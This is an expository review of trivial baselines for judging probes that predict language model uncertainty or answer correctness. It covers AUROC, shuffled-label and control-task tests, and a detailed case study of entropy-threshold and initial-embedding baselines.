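# Trivial baselines for probes that predict language model uncertainty or answer correctness

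## What the probes predict and why they need baselines

Large language models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts, so researchers have looked for ways to tell when an answer deserves trust. One popular method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the values a model computes internally to predict how uncertain the model is or whether its answer will be right. Such probes often score well, but a high score is hard to interpret on its own because much simpler predictors can score well on the same data. For instance, models tend to answer hard questions incorrectly, so a predictor that sees only the question may achieve most of the probe's score. Researchers build simple predictors like this, called trivial baselines, to measure how much of a probe's score can be achieved without using the model's internal values.

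### Hidden states, probabilities and probes

A language model first converts each token to a vector, or list of numbers, called its initial embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. The token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector as it stands after that layer. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) numbers the initial embedding as layer 0 and the outputs of the successive layers as layers 1, 2 and so on. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and its hidden states have 4,096 numbers for every token.

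In these models, a layer can update a token using earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. Many probes use that token for this reason. Its initial embedding, however, contains no information about the words before it.

After the last layer, a linear map turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

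pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These are the model's next-token probabilities, and entropy measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1, −2 and −2, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A single token with probability 1 would give 0 bits, and four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits.

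A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p̂ = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w holds one weight for every number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p̂ is high for examples with label 1 and low for examples with label 0, while the language model stays fixed. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters. That is enough to fit a few thousand training examples whatever their labels are, so only scores on held-out examples are informative.

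*LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical method. For each question, it pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and records the last token's hidden state at every layer. It then fits a linear probe (logistic regression) for each layer and keeps the layer that does best on a development set.

The next-token probabilities are a fixed function of the last layer's hidden state, and so is their entropy. A probe that predicts uncertainty from that layer may therefore be approximating a number that anyone could calculate from the model's output.

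### Uncertainty labels and correctness labels

Probes in this field predict either uncertainty or correctness. An uncertainty label records whether the model is unsure, and sometimes which kind of uncertainty it has. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two kinds with prompts about a Swedish lake. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks knowledge. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more training data could reduce it. The text "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and no amount of data would leave just one. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin. Entropy alone cannot separate the two kinds, since both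 prompts could produce an entropy of 1.5 bits.

Nobody knows the true distribution of continuations, so researchers need a substitute. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model. Another method samples many answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups, called the "semantic entropy". Some probes predict semantic entropy directly from hidden states, which avoids the repeated sampling.

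A correctness label records whether the answer was right, which can be hard to determine. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew 30 answers to each trivia question and compared each one with the reference answer as a string. A question with 20 right and 10 wrong answers entered the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. For programming tasks, the label can come from running tests on the code. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked models for the catalogue identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and marked a response wrong if it contained an identifier missing from a fixed knowledge base. This rule catches invented identifiers but misses real ones that belong to another technique.

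Marking rules like these can make the label reflect something other than knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four by picking at random. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that 60.6% of a small model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 new tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be parsed were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit had been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would have done well by predicting length.

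Uncertainty and correctness labels can disagree, because a model can be unsure and guess right, or put nearly all its probability on a mistake. Uncertainty about the next token is a property of the model's own computation, so one should expect to find it inside the model. Correctness depends on how an output relates to the world, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the model need not represent that relation at all.

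### Scoring a probe, and a trivial solution

Accuracy is the share of cases a predictor gets right after a threshold converts its scores to yes or no. It is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used a handwritten digit classifier that got 1.69% of test images wrong. A detector that marked all of the classifier's answers as correct would be 98.3% accurate but would miss every error.

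For this reason, most work on these probes reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor can have an excellent AUROC even if its probabilities are very inaccurate.

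A simple calculation shows how well a predictor can score on this measure with almost no information. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and gets 90% of the history questions and 30% of the chemistry questions right.

| Topic | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| History | 90 | 10 |
| Chemistry | 30 | 70 |

Now suppose a predictor gives every history question a score of 0.9 and every chemistry question 0.3, without using the model's hidden states or its answers. The 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones form 120 × 80 = 9,600 right-wrong pairs. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 of these, the right answer is in history and the wrong one is in chemistry, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly. In 30 × 10 = 300, the right answer is in chemistry and the wrong one is in history, so it ranks the pair incorrectly. The remaining 3,000 pairs have both answers in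 the same topic (90 × 10 in history and 30 × 70 in chemistry). These are ties, and each counts as half a correctly ranked pair, which adds 1,500. The AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or about 0.81.

Predicting "right" for history and "wrong" for chemistry is also correct on 160 of the 200 questions, or 80%, compared with 60% for predicting "right" every time. But the predictor is useless within either topic, where its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This is a trivial solution, a way to score well on the task without the internal information that the probe is supposed to detect. A probe on hidden states could reach an AUROC of 0.81 in the same way, since a hidden state computed from a chemistry question will very likely differ from one computed from a history question. The accuracies in the example are invented but plausible. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*,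 they range from 62.2% in one category of question to 19.5% in another.

### The first baselines and the first probes

Researchers were testing error detectors against simple baselines before today's language models existed. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives to its top choice, and treating a low value as a sign of error. They tried it on image recognition, sentiment in film reviews, sorting news stories by subject and part-of-speech tagging. The AUROC for telling right from wrong classifications was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.87 on a harder image set with 100 classes and 0.82 on the film reviews. The probabilities were poor measures of confidence (the digit classifier gave its wrong answers 86% on average), but wrong answers still tended to get lower probabilities than right ones, so the probabilities could be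 used to rank answers. Five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still rated the method a baseline that was nontrivial to beat for a related task, detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Also in 2016, Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes. Researchers combined the two ideas some years later, in work on whether a language model's activations indicate when its answers are right.

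Kadavath and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They adjusted the whole model rather than training a probe on a fixed one, but the aim was the same. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions. When trained only on trivia, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on completing passages of fiction.

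In a footnote, they also acknowledged that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, and they then compared two models of equal size trained on different data. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it could answer and 0.408 on questions that only the second could answer. The second model showed a similar gap in its own favour, so P(IK) reflected something specific to each model, though not much. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) examined the same concern with probes on fixed models. On full test sets, hidden states from a different model predicted the target model's correctness about as well as the target's own hidden states did, for all three targets in mathematics and for two of the three in factual questions. A model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage only on factual questions where the two models disagreed.

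In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did keep the language model fixed. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They made most of them by filling in sentences with values from tables, using a value from another row to make a statement false. They fed the statements to two language models and trained a small neural network on the hidden states to tell true from false. Every test used a topic absent from training, which rules out the simplest form of the history-and-chemistry trick. Accuracy at the best layer averaged 71% for one model and 83% for the other.

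Their baselines on the first model scored between 53% and 56%. These included prompting the model with labelled examples and training the same network on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the network could fit only 62.5% of its training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not simply memorising. These checks were decent for their time, but the statements were artificial. The probe's accuracy fell to 64% at best on 245 sentences that the first model had generated, before they tuned the threshold. Servedio et al. (2025) later challenged this line of work for relying on unrealistic synthetic statements.

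### What a baseline can and cannot establish

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what. A baseline supplies the comparison. If topic alone gives an AUROC of 0.81 and a probe gives 0.85, only the additional 0.04 can support the claim that the probe detects something deeper than topic. Sometimes the gain over a baseline is almost zero. In the identifier task of Li and colleagues, knowing which identifiers a response contained was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 on one model. Adding hidden states to a fuller baseline of outside information raised the score by 0.0016.

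A probe that only matches the topic baseline's AUROC might be using topic or something else, because two predictors can reach the same AUROC by ranking different cases well. Kirin found a similar tie on 1,164 logic questions, where the model's token probabilities plus simple facts about the question predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did. Kirin concluded that the comparison could not show how much of the probe's signal was question difficulty.

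A probe that beats one baseline may still rely on some other trivial feature. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Length cannot explain a gap that large, but the type of programming task might, and a length baseline does not test for that. Even a probe that beat every baseline anyone could think of would show only that the hidden states contain the information. Whether the model uses that information is a separate question, as Belinkov stresses, and answering it requires other experiments.

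A probe can look clearly better than its baselines if a strong baseline is left out. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a probe for a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Three predictors that used only the model's text or behaviour scored 0.668, 0.599 and 0.480. A baseline fitted to the model's entropy scored 0.727, and the 95% interval for the probe's lead over it ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the data do not show which of the two is better.

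## Choosing baselines to fit the claim

A high probe score can support several conclusions, and a baseline that could undermine one may be irrelevant to another. Researchers should therefore first write down which conclusion they want to draw. Usually it is that the probe is a useful detector, that the hidden state holds information missing from the visible text and output probabilities, or that the model represents something about its own knowledge.

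### Three claims and what would refute them

The *detector claim* is that the probe is useful for catching wrong or uncertain answers. This claim doesn't depend on how the probe works, so even a probe that only recognises chemistry questions may qualify. The claim fails only if another predictor works as well and needs no more resources. The measure should match the intended use, because different measures can favour different predictors. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the probe had a slightly higher AUROC than fitted entropy, but it missed more of the positive cases (71.4% versus 64.3%) when both thresholds allowed false alarms on 10% of negative cases.

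The *added-information claim* is that a probe can extract something from the hidden state that realistic predictors cannot extract from the visible text and the output probabilities. The hidden state cannot literally hold information that the text lacks, because the model computes it from the text, and no computation can add information about the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) proved, for example, that BERT's hidden states contain no more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. The test of the claim, which a later section explains, is to give a predictor everything visible and check whether adding hidden states improves it.

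A probe can detect errors very well and still add very little to a baseline. Li and colleagues found that hidden states alone detected errors better in the identifier task than on multiple-choice questions, but improved the baseline less. The AUROC gains for the two models were 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple choice, but at most 0.0040 on identifiers.

The *self-knowledge claim* is that the model represents something about its own knowledge, beyond how hard the question is. The claim is undermined if a question baseline, or a probe on another model's hidden states, matches the original probe. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the strongest prompt baseline when predicting correctness on all questions, but 2.5 points lower on obscure ones. Scores varied by more than that between test folds, so this experiment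 does not support the self-knowledge claim.

### What each kind of baseline tests

| Baseline | What it may use | Claim it tests | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label frequency | Only the share of each label in the training data | All three, as a minimum | None |
| Question | The question's text, topic, length or difficulty | Self-knowledge; also detector | A small text classifier |
| Output | Token probabilities or several sampled answers | Detector; added information | Almost nothing for one token's entropy; several extra answers for sampling |
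| Answer | The answer's length, format or wording | Added information; also detector | Almost nothing for length; a small classifier for wording |
| Another model's hidden states | The same question, processed by a different model | Self-knowledge | A run of a second model on every question |
| Early layers of the same model | Initial embeddings or the first few hidden states | Added information; self-knowledge | Almost nothing, since the model computes them anyway |

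Early layers have had little chance to process the text, so a probe that does as well on them as on later layers is probably responding to the words themselves. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the opposite pattern in a model with 0.6 billion parameters that was asked whether a candidate conclusion followed from a set of premises. Probes for the right verdict had an AUROC of at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 from layer 16 on. The later layers must have computed something useful, but the layer profile alone cannot show that they checked the logic.

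### Matching the baseline to the probe

A comparison is fair only if the probe and the baseline use information from the same point in the model's response. A hidden state taken after the answer can reflect that answer, which the input to a question-only baseline does not include. Even a cut meant to come before the answer can come too late. Kirin first cut each text just before its "final answer" line, then found that 871 of 1,557 logic answers (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion above the cut. A probe on those texts could succeed by checking a stated conclusion, so its lead over a question-only baseline would not show that it had predicted correctness before the model answered. The mismatch can also favour the baseline, for instance if it uses the whole answer and the probe uses only the prompt.

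The baseline should also learn from the same labels as the probe. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, the model answered yes to all 1,200 conclusions in the main test, half of which were false, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe reached 89.8%. That gap overstates the model's hidden knowledge, because its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" ranked the conclusions well and only the cut-off was badly placed. Fitting one threshold to the labels raised accuracy to 81.0%, which reduced the probe's lead from almost 40 points to 9. For the same reason, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses two baselines based on answer scores. One picks the highest-scoring of four options, and the other trains a linear classifier on all four scores.

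Tuning the probe and the baseline equally well takes more than identical settings, which can still handicap the baseline. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) showed this with image classifiers in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. They replaced the real correctness labels with labels drawn from a formula that used only the classifier's confidence, so internal features could not help. A small neural network still appeared to gain from those features in 308 of 600 tests. The training software kept the version with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers were comparing log loss and another measure of the predicted probabilities. On average, this rule picked the baseline's version from epoch 18, although its log loss was best at epoch 56. When they chose by log loss instead, the false gains in a controlled rerun fell from 50 out of 120 to none. Researchers should therefore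 use validation data to optimise each predictor for the measure they will report. If they pick the best of 32 layers for the probe, they should run a comparable search over the baseline's features.

Compute matters only for the detector claim. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs about 4,096 multiplications on top of a computation the model performs anyway. The output baselines in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) range from a single yes-or-no prompt, through the average entropy over up to 20 generated tokens, to three extra sampled answers. It would be unfair to dismiss a probe as a tool because sampling did better with several times the compute. But if the claim is about what the hidden state contains, a baseline that matches the probe refutes it no matter how much compute the baseline uses.

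### Null controls

A null control is a test in which the probe should find nothing, so a good score means there is a fault in the data or the procedure. The simplest such comparison is the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. It matters when the probe is scored by accuracy but not when it is scored by AUROC, because any constant prediction has an AUROC of 0.5.

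In a shuffled-label test, the researcher reassigns the labels at random, trains and tests the probe again in the same way, and repeats this B times. If k of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A small p-value means the training procedure rarely produces a score this high without a real link between hidden states and labels. The test detects overfitting because a flexible probe can memorise even shuffled training labels, but memorising them does not improve its score on held-out examples.

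The shuffled runs must repeat every choice that the researcher made using the labels. If a probe without any signal would score 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 64 independent attempts would score about 0.57. To account for this, *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), which studies content filters, takes the best of 64 scores in each of 200 shuffles and compares the real best score with those 200 best scores.

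Shuffling labels by source item can expose leakage between training and test data. Kirin reports that an earlier paper built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, which put near-copies of test rows into training. Shuffling the labels row by row would hide this leak, because the copies would get unrelated labels. When the labels are shuffled by source item, copies keep a common label, so a probe that memorises items will score above chance.

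An ordinary shuffle of the correctness labels doesn't detect a confounder such as topic. In the earlier history-and-chemistry example, predicting from topic alone gives an AUROC of 0.81. After a shuffle, both topics have about 60% right answers, so the same predictor averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The real score is more than eight standard deviations higher, so the topic predictor passes the test. This happens because topic does predict correctness, and the shuffle removes that relationship along with any others.

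In a logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a probe passed a shuffled-label test with p of at most 0.001. When they removed the premises, which made it impossible to check the logic, a probe on the conclusion alone still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full input. False conclusions made by negating a true one were especially easy to detect without the premises. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), one probe on brain recordings scored 0.836, compared with an average of 0.503 after the labels were shuffled, but the paper similarly warns that this does not test for every form of leakage or confounding.

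Shuffling labels within groups controls for a confounder that the researcher has identified. If one shuffles history labels only among history questions and chemistry labels only among chemistry questions, the topic predictor scores 0.81 every time, and a probe has to beat that score to pass. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, margins that position cannot explain.

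Another control replaces the probe's weights with a random direction. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), this tests whether any typical direction would do as well, while shuffled labels provide a stricter test of whether the fitting procedure alone would. A probe fitted to topic would easily beat a random direction. *Confidence Without Cause* notes that probe studies often compare against random directions or surface features. Its own probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11, much more than its margin over fitted entropy.

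A randomly initialised network is a more demanding baseline. It has the same architecture as the real model but has learned nothing, because its weights are random. Its hidden states still depend on the input words, so a probe can use them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to predict whether film reviews were positive from the hidden states of BERT and of 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Unlike the ordinary shuffle, this control can show that a probe may be relying on topic, because the random states may retain some topic information. It is still a weak question baseline, and a purpose-built text classifier will usually be better.

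### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels have no pattern that a probe could carry over to new examples, so they cannot measure how well it exploits a pattern unrelated to the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control that can. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on held-out sentences only by recognising words and remembering their labels. They defined

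selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but much of the neural network's accuracy could have come from memorising words. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe guess its part of speech.

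Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea behind the measure. They argue that, in terms of information, a probe learning the task is no different from a hidden state encoding the property, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They propose a *control function*, which changes the hidden states rather than the labels. It removes information, for example by replacing each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word regardless of context, and the researcher estimates how much information about the label is lost. BERT's hidden states gave a higher estimate of information about part of speech than this control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later found the two kinds of control equivalent as long as they are randomised.

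Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Hidden states contain information about even random labels, because they carry the identity of the word, which determines the label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it was the worst method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

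Control tasks are awkward to apply to answer correctness because most questions appear only once. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a simplified version that gives inputs random labels. If every question gets its own random label, the probe can learn nothing that carries over to held-out questions, so the control score stays near chance however much the probe can memorise. Measuring selectivity then amounts to running a shuffled-label test, and a probe that relies on the topic shortcut would look highly selective. A closer equivalent would give each topic a random label, which tests how easily the probe can recover the topic. For most claims about correctness, though, a question baseline addresses the same concern more directly.

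### An invented probe from start to finish

Suppose a team trains a linear probe to predict whether a model will answer quiz questions correctly. They train it on 3,000 questions in ten subjects and test it on 1,000 others. The probe's input is the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model answers, and the team picks the layer by cross-validation on the training questions. The model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 75%. The team wants to write that the model knows whether it knows the answer.

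This is the self-knowledge claim, so the main baselines are a text classifier on the question and a probe on another model's hidden states. Both use only the question, as the original probe does, and both are trained to predict whether the original model answered correctly. The team tunes the text classifier on the same folds and selects the best layer for the second probe too. Sampling ten answers would be a poor baseline here because the original probe makes its prediction before any answer is generated.

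The team runs the null controls first because they are quick. Always predicting the majority class gives 60% accuracy. Over 200 shuffles of the labels, with the layer chosen again each time, the AUROC averages 0.50 and never exceeds 0.56, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005. This is good evidence that the signal is real, but there is no evidence yet that it concerns the model's own knowledge. Shuffling labels only within each subject raises the average AUROC to 0.74, so recognising the subject could account for most of the score.

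The text classifier then reaches 0.79 and the probe on the other model 0.81. The 95% interval for the original probe's lead over the probe on the other model is −0.01 to +0.03. The team should drop the sentence about the model knowing what it knows, since a probe on another model's hidden states predicts the first model's errors about as well.

The detector claim may still hold. To test it, the team adds a baseline fitted to the entropy of the first answer token, which the model produces in the same pass. This baseline scores 0.76. The probe beats both it and the text classifier with almost no extra compute, while the second model takes far more compute to run. If the probe still beats both baselines on new questions, the team can recommend it for flagging likely errors on this kind of quiz, and should report the 0.79 next to the 0.82.

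## Entropy thresholds and initial embeddings: a worked case

In an early comparison of this kind, Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes in February 2024 to detect epistemic uncertainty and tested them against four simple predictors, each named and defined. Their language models (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Pythia) date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's, so the method matters more now than the scores.

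Ahdritz and colleagues wanted to find where a model is likely to make something up. In a post about the work, they explain that a low token probability is a poor sign of this because it also occurs wherever many words would do equally well.

### Labels from a larger model

To label tokens, the researchers ran a small and a large model over the same text, mainly LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B (7 billion and 65 billion parameters). They looked at tokens where the small model's entropy was high. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, the next token was knowable, so they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the large model was unsure too, they called the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". For example, in a passage about Robert Oppenheimer, the 7B model's top guesses for the first name of his doctoral supervisor were Max, Arnold and Albert, while a 30B model was much more certain.

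The probe predicts the label from the small model's hidden state just before that model predicts the token. The large model supplies labels for training and testing but gives the probe no input. Some probes were linear and others had one hidden layer of 2,048 units.

The text had to be new to both models, because a large model that had memorised an article would be confident even about words nobody could have predicted. The researchers therefore used 71,586 Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, and set aside 2,900 for testing.

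These labels can be wrong because the large model sometimes lacks knowledge too. Ahdritz and colleagues cite a biography that begins with a name, a date of birth in 1934 and the first digit of the date of death. The rest of that date has one right answer, but the 30B model's prediction was uncertain, so the label was aleatoric-like. Other labels are doubtful in the opposite direction. After a sentence about a Northern Irish football cup, followed by the word "The", the 30B model's prediction was nearly certain, though a human reader might see many ways to continue the text.

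The aleatoric-like class therefore mixes text that inherently has many plausible continuations with facts that neither model has learned. This could raise or lower a probe's score. For example, a probe that recognised obscure people, whose dates no model can predict, would match the labels well without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The researchers tried to build cleaner labels from Wikidata, a database of facts. They paired prompts that have one answer (who wrote this book) with reversed prompts that have many (name a book by this author), but could not make the prompts diverse enough.

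Strictly speaking, the probe predicts whether a particular larger model will be confident. The choice of larger model seems to matter little. A linear probe trained on the 30B model's labels had an AUROC of 0.87 on the 65B model's labels, compared with 0.88 for a probe trained on the 65B labels. But the two large models had the same training data, so they probably share many gaps in knowledge, which this test cannot detect.

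### The four baselines

Two regularities make the labels easier to predict than they should be. The entropies of the small and large models are strongly correlated, because text that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Some tokens are also good predictors of the entropy of the next-token prediction. After a full stop, for example, that entropy is high for almost any model. Ahdritz and colleagues designed their baselines around these two shortcuts.

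The *best entropy threshold* labels a token by whether the small model's entropy is above or below a cutoff. The researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on the evaluation data. This slightly inflates the baseline's accuracy but not its AUROC.

The *best entropy threshold after fine-tuning* baseline retrains the small model's output layer (the linear map from the last hidden state to the logits) to reproduce the large model's next-token probabilities, then applies a threshold to the new entropy. This makes the comparison fairer because the probe learns from the large model on recent articles, and the small model's original entropy reflects neither the large model nor those articles.

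*Small-model entropy* is the equivalent for regression, where the probe predicts the large model's entropy as a number. The baseline uses the small model's entropy, unchanged, as its prediction.

*Prediction from initial embeddings* trains a probe in the usual way but gives it the token's initial embedding instead of a later hidden state. That vector identifies the current token and nothing before it, so the baseline can succeed only if this one token predicts how confident the large model will be about the next. (In question answering, where every prompt may end with the same token, such a baseline needs a different design.)

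For the conference version, Ahdritz and colleagues added an ensemble. They fine-tuned the small model's output layer with 14 random seeds and used the mean and variance of the resulting entropies as predictors.

### Filtering out the shortcuts

The researchers also removed tokens from the data until the two shortcuts stopped working. They first kept only tokens for which the small model's entropy was at least 2 bits and below 3. Across all tokens, entropies range from 0 to about 10 bits and the small model's entropy predicts the large model's well, but within a one-bit band the correlation is negligible. They repeated some of the experiments with bands of 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 bits.

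The next filter kept a token only if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits (a confident case) or within 0.1 bits of the small model's entropy (an unsure case). It dropped a token if, for example, the small model's entropy was 2.5 bits and the large model's was 1.2. The resulting gap between the classes makes the task easier, and nobody could use the classifier as it stands, because applying the filter requires the large model's entropy.

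The last filter balanced the classes separately for every preceding token. Suppose n₀ confident and n₁ unsure cases follow a given token. The filter discarded each case in class l at random with probability

1 − min(n₀, n₁) / nₗ

so that about the same number remained in each class. Doing this for every preceding token also balances the two classes overall.

An invented example with two preceding tokens shows the effect.

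| Preceding token | Confident before | Unsure before | Confident after | Unsure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 100 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| "in" | 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A predictor that uses only the preceding token gives cases after "in" the higher score. Before the filter, there are 400 × 1,100 = 440,000 pairs of one confident and one unsure case. The predictor ranks 300 × 900 = 270,000 of them correctly and 100 × 200 = 20,000 incorrectly, and 150,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (270,000 + 75,000) / 440,000, or about 0.78. After the filter, there are 300 × 300 = 90,000 pairs, of which it ranks 20,000 correctly and 20,000 incorrectly, with 50,000 ties. The AUROC is then 0.5, and no other scoring of the two tokens would raise it.

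### The scores

These are the AUROCs and the gap for tokens in the 2-to-3-bit band on held-out Wikipedia articles. The linear probes used a middle layer for LLaMA and Pythia and the last layer for Llama 2.

| Small and large model | Linear probe | Entropy threshold | Threshold after fine-tuning | Initial embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 30B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.63 | – |
| LLaMA 7B, 65B | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
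| Llama 2 7B, 70B | 0.90 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Pythia 1.4B, 12B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.75 | – |

The ensemble did little better than the fine-tuned threshold. For LLaMA 7B and 65B, the conference version gives the ensemble's AUROC as 0.60 in the main table and 0.68 in the appendix. The appendix also lists an accuracy of 0.60, so the main table probably shows accuracy by mistake.

The researchers also tested without the gap, dividing tokens at a single cutoff of 1 bit in the large model's entropy. The linear probe's score for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83, and the entropy threshold scored 0.58. Most of the fall seems to come from tokens close to the cutoff, which the probes classified no better than chance. A nonlinear probe scored 0.83 in this setting and 0.89 when tested only on tokens outside the gap. A similar probe trained with the gap had scored 0.92.

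### What the low baseline scores mean

The filters account for much of the lead of 0.93 over 0.54. Banding removes nearly all the variation in the small model's entropy, so a threshold on that entropy can predict little. Balancing by preceding token similarly removes the predictive value of initial embeddings, which should score 0.5 apart from chance variation. Scores of 0.54 for both therefore mainly confirm that the filters worked. Because the tables cover only tokens within a band, they can't show how strong the shortcuts are in ordinary text.

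The confirmation is still useful because the probe was tested on the same filtered tokens, so its 0.93 cannot come from the preceding token alone, and very little of it can come from the small model's entropy. The evidence about initial embeddings is thin, though, because it comes from one row in one table, for one pair of models. Both the AUROC and the accuracy in that row are identical to the entropy threshold's.

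The fine-tuned threshold is more informative because banding does not limit its score in the same way. The bands use the small model's original entropy, and tokens that all started between 2 and 3 bits can have very different entropies after fine-tuning. This baseline reached 0.75 for Pythia, which cuts the probe's lead to 0.12. For LLaMA 7B and 65B, the lead is 0.27, or 0.22 if the probe is also limited to the last layer, where it scored 0.88.

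Even this comparison is hard to interpret. The retrained output layer applies new weights to the last hidden state, so it is partly a probe itself and may extract information that was not visible in the original probabilities. A high score for it would therefore not prove that the original output was enough. It may also be a poorly tuned baseline, because it was trained to match the large model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while the probe was trained to predict the label.

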